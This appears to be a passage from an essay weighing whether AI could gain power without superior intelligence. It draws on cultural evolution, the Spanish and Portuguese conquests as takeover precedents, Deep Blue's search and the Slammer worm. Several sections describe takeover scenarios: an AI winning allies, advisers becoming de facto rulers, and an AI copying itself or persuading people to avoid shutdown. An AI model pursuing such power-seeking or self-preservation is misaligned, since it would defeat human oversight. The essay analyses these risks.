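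On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, and both ape species about 35%. If the children had simply been more intelligent overall, they should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for learning from others, which appears early and helps them acquire their group's knowledge.

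The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the signals of another species, which may explain part of the gap in the social scores. Many of the apes were also years older than the children. An adult human would do far better than any chimpanzee on physical problems too, and the experiment can't show how much of that lead comes from being taught by others and how much from further brain development.

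### Knowledge that accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the study, uses the term "cultural ratchet" for what this talent makes possible. Someone improves a fishing net, the neighbours copy it, and their children start from the improved net instead of inventing nets again. After enough generations the group has tools that no member could have invented alone.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), argues that knowledge accumulated over generations explains human dominance better than individual cleverness does. He gives examples of capable people who fared badly without local knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived without difficulty. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo, as the Yandruwandha did, but didn't follow all the steps that made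 it safe to live on.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, compares two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, as well as banks, the internet and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace infers that a machine merely as smart as a human should, by itself, achieve about as little as Alice.

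One reply is that culture itself needed a better brain. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as ways of cracking nuts, but they hardly build on them. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn to talk, while a child in the same home does. Some difference between their brains must explain this.

The reply works for the contrast between humans and chimpanzees, but not for the contrast between Alice and Bob. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without farming or writing. Nearly all the growth in human power came in roughly the last 12,000 years, too fast for changes in the brain to explain much of it. A better brain let humans accumulate knowledge, and that accumulated knowledge explains most of the growth in their power. The important question for AI is therefore whether a system can use humanity's knowledge and add to it, which it may be able to do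 without being smarter than the people who produced that knowledge.

Language models acquire much of humanity's accumulated knowledge by training on text. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe such models as a form of the cultural ratchet that can compute. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the wider economy, but the system he worked in was more capable than he was. They expect the next leap to come from large societies of people and AI agents. An agent can already copy itself, split a hard problem among the copies and combine the results, which is a step towards what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

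Their main evidence comes from how single models reason. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it starts to write out something like a debate between several people, and strengthening this habit makes it more accurate. This supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it isn't evidence that improvements accumulate. For that to happen, they must be stored somewhere. An agent that keeps no memory after a task can pass improvements on only by leaving notes where later agents will find them, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

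Grace adds that text does not contain everything people know. People also learn by copying habits, and a factory's owner benefits from solutions its builders never wrote down. Her best guess is still that AI systems will draw on shared knowledge and coordinate better than humans do. If she is right, the cultural account gives more reason to worry about a system of ordinary intelligence, because such a system would start with Bob's inheritance rather than Alice's.

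### Conquest without superior intelligence

If knowledge and organisation matter more than cleverness, small groups should sometimes have defeated much larger ones that were just as clever. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives three examples in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and in 1521 he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system could start small and take over much of the world with only moderate advantages.

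Neither his explanation nor that of the historian Camilla Townsend requires the Europeans to have been more intelligent. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Townsend treats Spanish technology as decisive but, following the biologist Jared Diamond, traces it to farming. Parts of Eurasia had protein-rich wild plants, such as wheat and peas, that made it worthwhile to settle early. Mexico's farmers first had to spend millennia turning a nearly useless grass into maize. Longer settlement led to larger populations and more inventions.

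Townsend also rejects the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god, which would blame their defeat on credulity. Cortés never mentioned it in his letters. The tale of the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east appears in full only in texts from the 1560s, a generation after the war. In her view, the Aztecs saw at once that the newcomers had better equipment and responded sensibly.

The three conquests combined similar advantages in different proportions:

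| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Horses, steel, cannons, and ships built for the lake around the capital | Horses and steel, with guns useful mainly for surprise | Better ships, armour and cannons, though some enemies had more guns |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic before he arrived, which helped to start a civil war | No role |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault | Inca generals and rival factions | Local forces in many battles |
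| Experience | Earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean | Advice from Cortés | A century of Portuguese expeditions around Africa |

Technology gave the Spaniards a large advantage in the open. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but Spanish metal armour stopped most of the arrows. *Burying the White Gods* reports that Cortés recorded the first death among his men several weeks and numerous battles into the final campaign. The advantage shrank in narrow places. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital in 1520, they killed 400 to 600 of them on the causeways. Kokotajlo adds that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

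Disease is the most disputed factor. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the AI Impacts essay, argued that it was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett added that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

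Kokotajlo replied that an empire with 10,000 times as many people as the force attacking it would still have 1,000 times as many after disease killed 90% of its people. Barnett answered that an epidemic kills commanders, leaves fields untended and leads survivors to blame one another, so a state that loses 90% of its people may lose nearly all its ability to fight. The disagreement therefore depends on how well the empires could still organise themselves, which can't be determined from population alone.

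Kokotajlo later published what he expected to find in a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and then read it. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50%. He relies heavily on the claim that Cortés ruled Mexico through its captive emperor, Moctezuma, for several months before smallpox arrived. Townsend gives good reasons to doubt this. Cortés sent nobody news of his supposed triumph, though his men could build ships, and his account describes Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in charge the next. The arrest probably came only in April 1520, when a rival Spanish army landed and Cortés had little left to lose. Cortés also had a legal motive for dating the arrest earlier, because his king could annex land only after its ruler submitted or after a just war.

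Townsend still thinks that Europeans were bound to win in the end, because a later expedition would have succeeded if Cortés had failed. This reason supports only part of Kokotajlo's case. It relies partly on Spain's ability to keep sending ships, whereas Kokotajlo emphasises how little help the conquerors needed from home.

Local allies supplied nearly all the fighters. The roughly 1,000 Spaniards in the last assault on Tenochtitlan made up little more than 1% of their own side. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated whole empires. Many historians now describe peoples such as the Tlaxcalans as using the Spaniards for their own ends in a larger Mesoamerican war. Dyck also criticises the tradition of the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott for putting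 a few bold Europeans at the centre. Kokotajlo appears to have used Prescott's books.

But the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and made peace after Cortés had burned more than ten of their villages, so they did not choose their partner freely. Townsend concludes that technology won Cortés his allies and let him keep them. The historian Matthew Restall gives technology less weight, naming disease and political rivalries alongside Spanish steel, according to a summary of his views by the news outlet ICT. He regards the theory that weapons explain everything as a new version of the old belief in European superiority, according to SuperSummary, a study guide to his book.

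Of the conquerors' advantages, experience is the most like intelligence, because it also leads to good decisions. Kokotajlo first spoke of the conquerors' "cunning", but he thought it implausible that one small region had produced so many gifted commanders at once, so he attributed it to practice instead. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Their emperor went to meet a force he knew almost nothing about and was ambushed. If he had heard about Moctezuma, he might have stayed away without being any cleverer.

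The factors depended on one another, so assigning each a percentage makes little sense. Without allies the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed, and they would have had less to offer an ally if they had lacked horses and steel. Afonso's victories show that outnumbered Europeans could win without an epidemic, although holding a port with a fleet's support is much easier than ruling an inland empire.

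### Where the comparison with AI fails

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would have 128,000 fighters after eight victories. On this model, a force's initial size matters much less than whether it gains more from each fight than it loses. An AI system could grow the same way if people joined it, obeyed it or gave it resources. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between groups of people in which the side with AI advisers wins, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

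AI systems lack some of the advantages that made the Spanish conquests possible in the sixteenth century. The Spaniards had horses and steel, which their opponents did not. But people build AI systems, and defenders can use similar ones, so Grace thinks AI systems should be compared with humans who have the best available AI tools. News also travels faster now. The Incas had no warning from Mexico, but today governments everywhere can learn of a serious attack within hours.

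An AI system's supplies are also easier to cut off than an army's. Cortés depended on local people for food, and the residents of Tenochtitlan stopped feeding his men, but his army could march to another city. An AI system needs electricity and specialised computers, and its operators can shut it down unless it can copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to keep it running.

The choice of cases also makes the conquerors look more capable than they were. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked, on the grounds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But he also estimates that between six and twelve other parties wandered around the continent, found little and died. Pedro de Alvarado, another Spanish conqueror, had experience and similar weapons when he set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Dyck recounts that Alvarado's expedition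 suffered terribly in the snow of the Andes, then found that a rival Spaniard had got there first. The Portuguese won nothing comparable in China or Japan.

These differences make the conquests a weaker guide to what AI will do. They matter less for the narrower point that a group can overpower a much larger one without being more intelligent, because one clear case is enough to show that. Instead of steel and horses, an AI system might have better software for drones, or detailed knowledge of which people in an organisation distrust each other.

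### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar view of history to argue against the fear of superintelligence. They note that people today are biologically much like people of the distant past but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They infer that power matters here rather than intelligence. On their view, people would lose control of AI only if its capabilities grew and those capabilities gave it power. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing and want to stop them from turning into power, for example by giving systems only the permissions they need and monitoring what they do.

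This is less reassuring about a mediocre system with many permissions than about a brilliant one with few, such as a program that can prove theorems no human can but can only send its proofs to one mathematician. If a bank let a program no better at its job than an average clerk approve payments on a million accounts without a second signature, a simple error, or a fraudster who learned how to fool the program, could do more damage than the theorem prover. Testing the model before release would not reveal the problem, because the danger comes largely from what the bank has connected it to.

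Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy also depends on people keeping permissions narrow even when this slows work or loses business. Each approval that a program handles alone saves an employee's time, and a bank that insists on a second signature may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people can limit how much power a capable system gets, but companies and governments still have to set those limits.

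### How much advantage does intelligence give?

Grace goes further and doubts that greater intelligence reliably leads to greater power. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major political force. Money, allies, reputation and legal rights also help people get what they want, and an AI system may have none of them. She knows of no good reason to think that being more intelligent would eventually make up for having less of all the others.

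One objection is that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much about a machine far beyond them. Grace answers that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, a gap similar to that between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But much of this range in skill comes from years of practice, and players with very different ratings may be similarly intelligent. The salary figures compare people who live under the same laws and use the same technology, so they can't show what would happen if one side thought a thousand times faster.

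Grace's argument about scale is stronger. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. She therefore doesn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than von Neumann to out-invent a whole society. It would make a large contribution to one project, and the profits would probably go to its owners. Grace makes an exception for a set of AI systems whose combined abilities exceed those of a large number of people.

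She also applies the standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations, which pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and have goals that differ from those of humanity in general. The argument seems to imply that corporations will destroy us, yet people mostly keep them under control. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to carry out a monstrous plan. That difference is real, but the defender then has to rely on it, and not simply on the fact that something more capable than a person has goals of its own.

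Grace's objections count against the view that superior intelligence is enough to gain power, but a system of ordinary intelligence could still be dangerous if it already had money, allies or access.

### Whether superintelligence would be weak

Some sceptics think that even a superintelligent system with bad goals and no safeguards would fail to take over the world. They argue that intelligence does not make anyone all-knowing or all-powerful. A brilliant general, for example, still needs fuel for his tanks and can't predict next month's weather. A takeover would likewise involve many steps that require capital and dealings with systems too complex to forecast.

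Their opponents reply that a system doesn't have to be all-powerful, only better than the people trying to stop it. Cortés could not predict how his campaign would go either. The need for capital is also a weak barrier for a system that companies build to make money. The sceptical argument may also rule out too much, because human plotters need capital and face complex systems too, yet few people would conclude that humans could never cause a catastrophe for their own species.

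Some of these critics add that superintelligence might not be necessary. If AI systems one day run factories, armies and biological laboratories, they could use that control to threaten humanity without exceptional intelligence. A sceptic can answer that control of a laboratory does not guarantee that an attack would kill most people, let alone everyone. Showing that a disaster is possible does not establish that it is likely, and killing every human would be much harder than causing a disaster on the scale of a war.

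If AI systems acquire dangerous abilities gradually over twenty years, people may learn from smaller accidents and decide which powers to withhold. They will have much less chance to do so if the abilities arrive within a year or two. But a slow transition has its own danger, because people who have come to rely on a system for electricity or payroll can no longer switch it off without harming themselves.

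## Deep Blue and the Slammer worm as machines without general intelligence

Cortés and his opponents were all human, so two much simpler systems come closer than their wars to showing what speed and numbers achieve without human intelligence behind each decision. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, disrupted networks around the world within minutes.

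Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by four points to two. The machine won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5, with a draw counting as half a point, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. By then it could examine about 200 million positions per second, whereas APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002) puts Kasparov's rate at about three.

IBM's own website for the matches answered "no" to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, argued that IBM was confusing AI with the imitation of human thought, and that programs that search through moves and score the results had been central to AI since its early days. Kasparov said after the first match that he had seen signs of intelligence, but of "an inefficient, inflexible kind". This dispute is mostly about terminology, and the machine's abilities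 depended on how it chose its moves.

### How Deep Blue looked ahead

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of positions. It generates every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on. The tree soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth, measured in half-moves, or plies (a ply is a move by one side), and scores each final position. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) explains that the score depends mainly on which pieces each side has left, with adjustments for such things as the safety of the king. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

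Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that one of White's moves keeps the game level even after Black's best reply. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it examines wins White's queen. Black may have an even better reply, but White already has good reason to reject the second move, so the program can skip the other thirty or so replies. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the minimum score that one side can already guarantee itself, and beta is the maximum to which the other side can already limit it. The program stops examining a position once its score can no longer affect the choice of move. Pruning doesn't make the program play worse, because a full search to the same depth would give the same score.

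The saving is largest when the program happens to try the best move first at every point. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that, with *W* legal moves in every position and a depth of *D* half-moves, it must then still score

*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding *D*/2 up and down. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, which gives these totals:

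| Depth in half-moves | Final positions without pruning | With perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 105 million |
| 12 | 3.4 million trillion | 3.7 billion |

At 200 million positions per second, three minutes of thinking covers 36 billion positions. That is enough to search six half-moves ahead without pruning and twelve with perfect pruning. Even with perfect pruning, every two further half-moves multiply the work by 35, so each one multiplies it by about six (the square root of 35) on average. A machine six times as fast therefore searches about one half-move further, and one a thousand times as fast searches just under four further.

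Real programs came close to this ideal. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, list four strong chess programs that searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many positions as the minimum. By the sixfold rule, searching 2.2 times the minimum reduces the depth a program can reach by less than half of one half-move. The factor of six is only a rule of thumb because, as they also warn, real games are less regular than the formula. A player in check has few legal replies, for example, and different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which the program needs to examine only once.

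### What the chips and the grandmasters added

Deep Blue's speed came from chips designed only for chess. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article on the match, reports that its forerunner *Chiptest* examined 50,000 positions per second. By 1997 the speed had grown by a factor of 4,000. If looking one half-move further ahead requires examining six times as many positions, that increase added fewer than five half-moves to the search.

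*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, describes 32 linked computers with 512 chess chips, though other accounts give 480. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Together the chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions per second, about five times the actual 200 million. Different chips can examine the replies to different moves at the same time, but a chip can skip a line only if the search has already found the score that makes the line pointless. Until then, it must either wait or do work that may turn out to be useless.

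Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is rated *d* points higher than an opponent should score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 242 points. A player with that advantage should score about 80%. The Deep Blue team had made a similar estimate of 200 points when it planned its hardware. Each equal gain in strength therefore requires multiplying the computing power again.

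Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess programs' strength in this history, but that doesn't mean it caused 88% of the improvement. Programmers were improving the software over the same decades, so the two causes are hard to separate. Good software can also make up for much slower hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer.

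Deep Blue improved between the two matches for reasons besides speed. Its speed roughly doubled, which should add 60 to 75 rating points, while the match scores, taken at face value, imply a gain of about 180. Six games are far too few to measure this reliably, and Kasparov would have won the rematch if he had won the last game, which he lost after an early blunder. Still, Hsu calls speed "secondary" in the design of the new chips. IBM also hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the machine's chess knowledge, improved how it scored positions and enabled its staff to adjust that scoring between games.

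In Deep Blue, speed only partly replaced intelligence. Experts had built much of their judgement into the machine beforehand, and its speed allowed it to apply that judgement to billions of positions that no expert had time to look at.

### All three abilities, but only on the board

Within chess, Deep Blue could plan, attack and defend. It chose each move by evaluating positions that might arise several moves later. In the last game of its rematch with Kasparov, it sacrificed a knight for an overwhelming position, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves. Its search considered the opponent's best replies, so it also found defences that a human player could easily miss.

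Deep Blue's defence was weaker against threats beyond the depth of its search. Marsland describes a program that is about to lose its queen and puts four pawns, one after another, in the way of the attacking piece. Each pawn delays the loss, until it lies too deep for the search to find. The program then scores the position as if it had given up four pawns to save its queen, although it will still lose the queen. Kasparov took advantage of a similar limitation in 1996. He said he had tried not to give the machine any concrete goal to calculate toward.

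Outside chess, Deep Blue had none of the three abilities. It could choose only among legal chess moves, so it couldn't bribe the referee, copy itself to another computer or stop someone from unplugging it. It also had no way to prevent IBM from retiring it to a museum after its victory.

More speed would not have changed that. A search of this kind needs a list of possible actions and a way to score the results. In chess, the rules provide the list, and experts had spent decades improving the scoring. According to the reference page *Alpha Beta*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, remarked that chess programs depend on the limited number of moves worth examining and that the same ideas were inadequate for Go. After one move by each side, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has more than 130,000.

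Faster search helps even less in everyday life. If someone had 1,000 possible actions at each step, each further step would multiply the work by about 32 even with perfect pruning, so a machine a thousand times as fast could search only two steps further. A thief planning a robbery has more than 1,000 options, and no rulebook lists them. Search speed is therefore a poor substitute for judgement in an open world, where a planner needs to ignore most options without examining them.

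Later chess programs relied more on judgement. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network learned to score positions and suggest moves, which concentrated the search on a few promising lines. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading program of the older kind, examined 70 million. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

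AlphaZero still needed a great deal of parallel computing. Its developers used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games, and it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Much of the computing had moved from the match to the training, where many fast processors improved the program's judgement of positions instead of deepening its search.

Stockfish's developers later made a similar trade. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports a test in which version 11 examined about 7.5 million positions per second, while version 12, which scored positions with a neural network, examined 4.6 million. Modern programs also skip lines that merely look unpromising, which is riskier than alpha-beta pruning. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep. Stockfish 14 found the right move only at a nominal depth of 37, because its rules of thumb had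 steered the search toward other moves.

AlphaZero's learning method was more general than Deep Blue's design, since the same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. But its developers trained a separate version for each game, and the chess version, like Deep Blue, could only play chess.

### Seventy-five thousand computers in ten minutes

Slammer did act in the open world, but it made no judgements. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, describe how it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, but many computers still lacked it. The worm's code took up 376 bytes, about as much as three or four sentences of English. With addressing information, it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, a packet being the unit in which computers send data over the internet. Each infected computer sent this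 packet to random internet addresses as fast as it could, and any vulnerable computer that received one began to do the same.

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday, 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the first technical report, estimates that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable computers. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour and regard this as a minimum.

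The early growth follows the same equation as a simple epidemic:

d*I*/d*t* = *K* · *I* · (1 − *I*/*N*)

Here *I* is the number of infected computers, *N* is the number of vulnerable ones, including those already infected, and *K* is the rate at which one infected computer infects others while nearly all vulnerable computers are still uninfected. At first *I*/*N* is close to zero, so each infected computer infects others at a constant rate and growth is exponential. Once half of the vulnerable computers are infected, half of the packets that reach a vulnerable computer reach one that already has the worm, so each copy spreads half as fast.

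A rough calculation shows why the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 computers were vulnerable, about one random address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. An infected computer sent around 4,000 packets per second on average, enough to find a vulnerable one about every 14 seconds. Because each newly infected computer immediately joined the search, the total would have doubled in about ten seconds. The true number of vulnerable computers was probably above 75,000, which would bring the estimate closer to the measured 8.5 seconds.

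If the number of infected computers had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have grown from one to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The actual spread took longer, partly because the worm was running out of computers to infect and partly because its copies were competing for bandwidth, the amount of data that a network connection can carry per second. If 75,000 computers had each kept sending 4,000 packets per second, the total would have been 300 million packets per second. The actual total peaked at a little over 55 million after about three minutes. Copies on the same network shared its connection to the outside, so each additional copy slowed the others down, and some networks failed completely under the load.

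Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected more computers than Slammer, over 359,000, but its infections took about 37 minutes to double. It had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could send itself. Slammer didn't need an answer, so its spread was limited by throughput rather than latency, which made it about 260 times as fast.

The number of copies also made up for flaws in the worm. Slammer's author had made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But different copies started from different random values, and together they covered the parts that any one of them would have missed.

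Slammer caused damage only by flooding networks with packets; it contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. It disabled data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. It also led airlines to cancel flights and interfered with elections. In most cases, an organisation's own infected computers had blocked its connection or crashed its equipment. Moore and colleagues think the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried destructive instructions or attacked more widely used software.

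### When the defenders responded

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the kind of packet that Slammer used. This was easy because every copy sent the same recognisable packet through a channel that few important services needed. Blocking stopped most of the worm's traffic but prevented hardly any infections, since the worm had already reached nearly every vulnerable computer. Moore and colleagues concluded that people cannot react fast enough to contain such a worm and that defences have to be automatic.

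Of the three abilities, Slammer had only attack, and it could attack in only one way. Its author did whatever planning there was when choosing the flaw and writing the code. The worm also had no defence, although it didn't need one in the first ten minutes, when nobody could respond in time. Once the filters were in place, it couldn't switch to another channel or look for a second flaw, so the remaining copies went on sending the same packet.

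A slightly different worm could have been much harder to remove. Moore and colleagues suggest that it could have stopped sending packets once it had infected the vulnerable computers, then stayed hidden on more than 75,000 of them for later use. Investigators might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. This would have required more foresight from the worm's author but hardly any intelligence in the worm itself, since a fixed rule that made each copy stop sending packets after ten minutes would have achieved much of the same effect.

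A fixed rule works only until defenders find a way around it. To keep doing harm after that, an attacker has to change its methods. Planning is one way to do this, but not the only one. Influenza keeps reinfecting people because the virus mutates, and variants that escape their immunity spread. Slammer couldn't adapt this way because its copies all carried the same code. A criminal can also rewrite a worm by hand, but then a person is doing the planning. Without evolution or human help, a program would have to recognise what its opponents had done and choose a new approach that might work.

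How much this limits the danger depends on whether the first attack does lasting damage. A worm could delete the databases on 75,000 computers in minutes, and blocking it an hour later would not restore the data. But keeping control of those computers for a month while their owners tried to remove the intruder would require responding to an opponent, which Deep Blue could do only in chess, and acting on real networks, which Slammer could do only in one fixed way.

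## Serial and parallel work in a brain and in a language model

To stay in a network, an intruder has to keep responding to the defenders. Each response depends on what happened before, so extra copies of the intruder shorten this work much less than extra copies of the Slammer worm shortened its search for victims. Brains and language models both do a great deal in parallel within each step and take the steps one after another. The common picture of human thought as serial and computing as parallel, which would make such work a human strength, is therefore wrong. Even a small question, such as which day of the week comes 100 days after a Tuesday, shows this pattern in both.

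### The question in a brain

Reading the question is parallel work. Each eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour and fine detail, and they all respond at once. About a million nerve fibres carry the signals from each eye towards the brain. The primary visual cortex then processes them in some 10,000 modules, each of which has around 100,000 neurons and handles a small patch of the scene. These neurons are a small part of the brain's total of about 86 billion.

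The reader has to work out the answer one step at a time, however. She recalls that weekdays repeat every seven days, finds that 14 weeks make 98 days, sees that two days remain, and counts from Tuesday to Thursday. She can't find the remainder before she has the 98, and she can't work out a second date at the same time.

Even recognising a word or a face takes some steps in a row, but there cannot be many of them, as the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in 1982. A neuron needs several milliseconds to combine its inputs and pass on a signal, and a person recognises a familiar object in about half a second. At five milliseconds per step, that leaves time for about 100 steps. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called this limit the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of thought. A computer program of that era could use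 millions of steps in a row for a similar task, because computer components switched about a million times as fast as neurons. The brain has to make up for its slowness by doing most of the work in parallel.

The "100-step" argument limits the number of steps in a row, but a billion neurons working at once can still do a lot of computing in a hundred steps. The argument also applies only to things people do in a second or less. A chess player who thinks about a move for 20 minutes has time for 240,000 steps of five milliseconds.

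### Ten bits per second

When people act deliberately, very little of what their senses take in affects what they do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) used measurements from almost a century of research to estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

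Their main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words per minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Tasks without typing give similar results. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studied it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. Most of the other figures lie between 5 and 50 bits per second, with reading and object recognition at the top.

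By contrast, the cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. A single neuron in the cortex can carry about as much information per second as all of a person's behaviour.

Some of the huge ratio between the two rates comes from what the researchers chose to count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that the behavioural rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task, so it includes which key a person presses but not small differences in how hard they press it. The figure for the eye counts everything the cones could signal, useful or not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to Case Western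 Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

The rate also doesn't measure how hard someone is thinking. A chess player who picks one of 35 legal moves after three minutes has produced about five bits, or 0.03 bits per second. The typist's rate is more than 300 times as high, but nobody would say she is thinking 300 times as much.

Other experiments provide evidence that deliberate thought is serial. People given two tasks at once have to wait briefly after the first before they can respond to the second. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would give them a big advantage.

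Nobody knows why people think about only one thing at a time. A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the reason, because a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains steered a single body towards food, and that thinking still follows one path at a time because it evolved from that process. Even if they are right, this doesn't explain what imposes the limit in today's brain. Until someone finds out, there is little reason to expect every intelligent system to have the same limit.

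### The question in a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token of the question into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, it combines each token's list with information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The model processes all the question's tokens at the same time within a layer, but it has to run the layers in order because each one uses the previous layer's output.

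After the last layer, the model produces one new token. It adds this token to the text and runs through the layers again to get the next one. If it writes "14 weeks are 98 days, so two days remain", it can use the 98 when it works out the remainder, much as the human reader did. The model therefore works in series from one token to the next, using a broad, parallel computation to produce each one.

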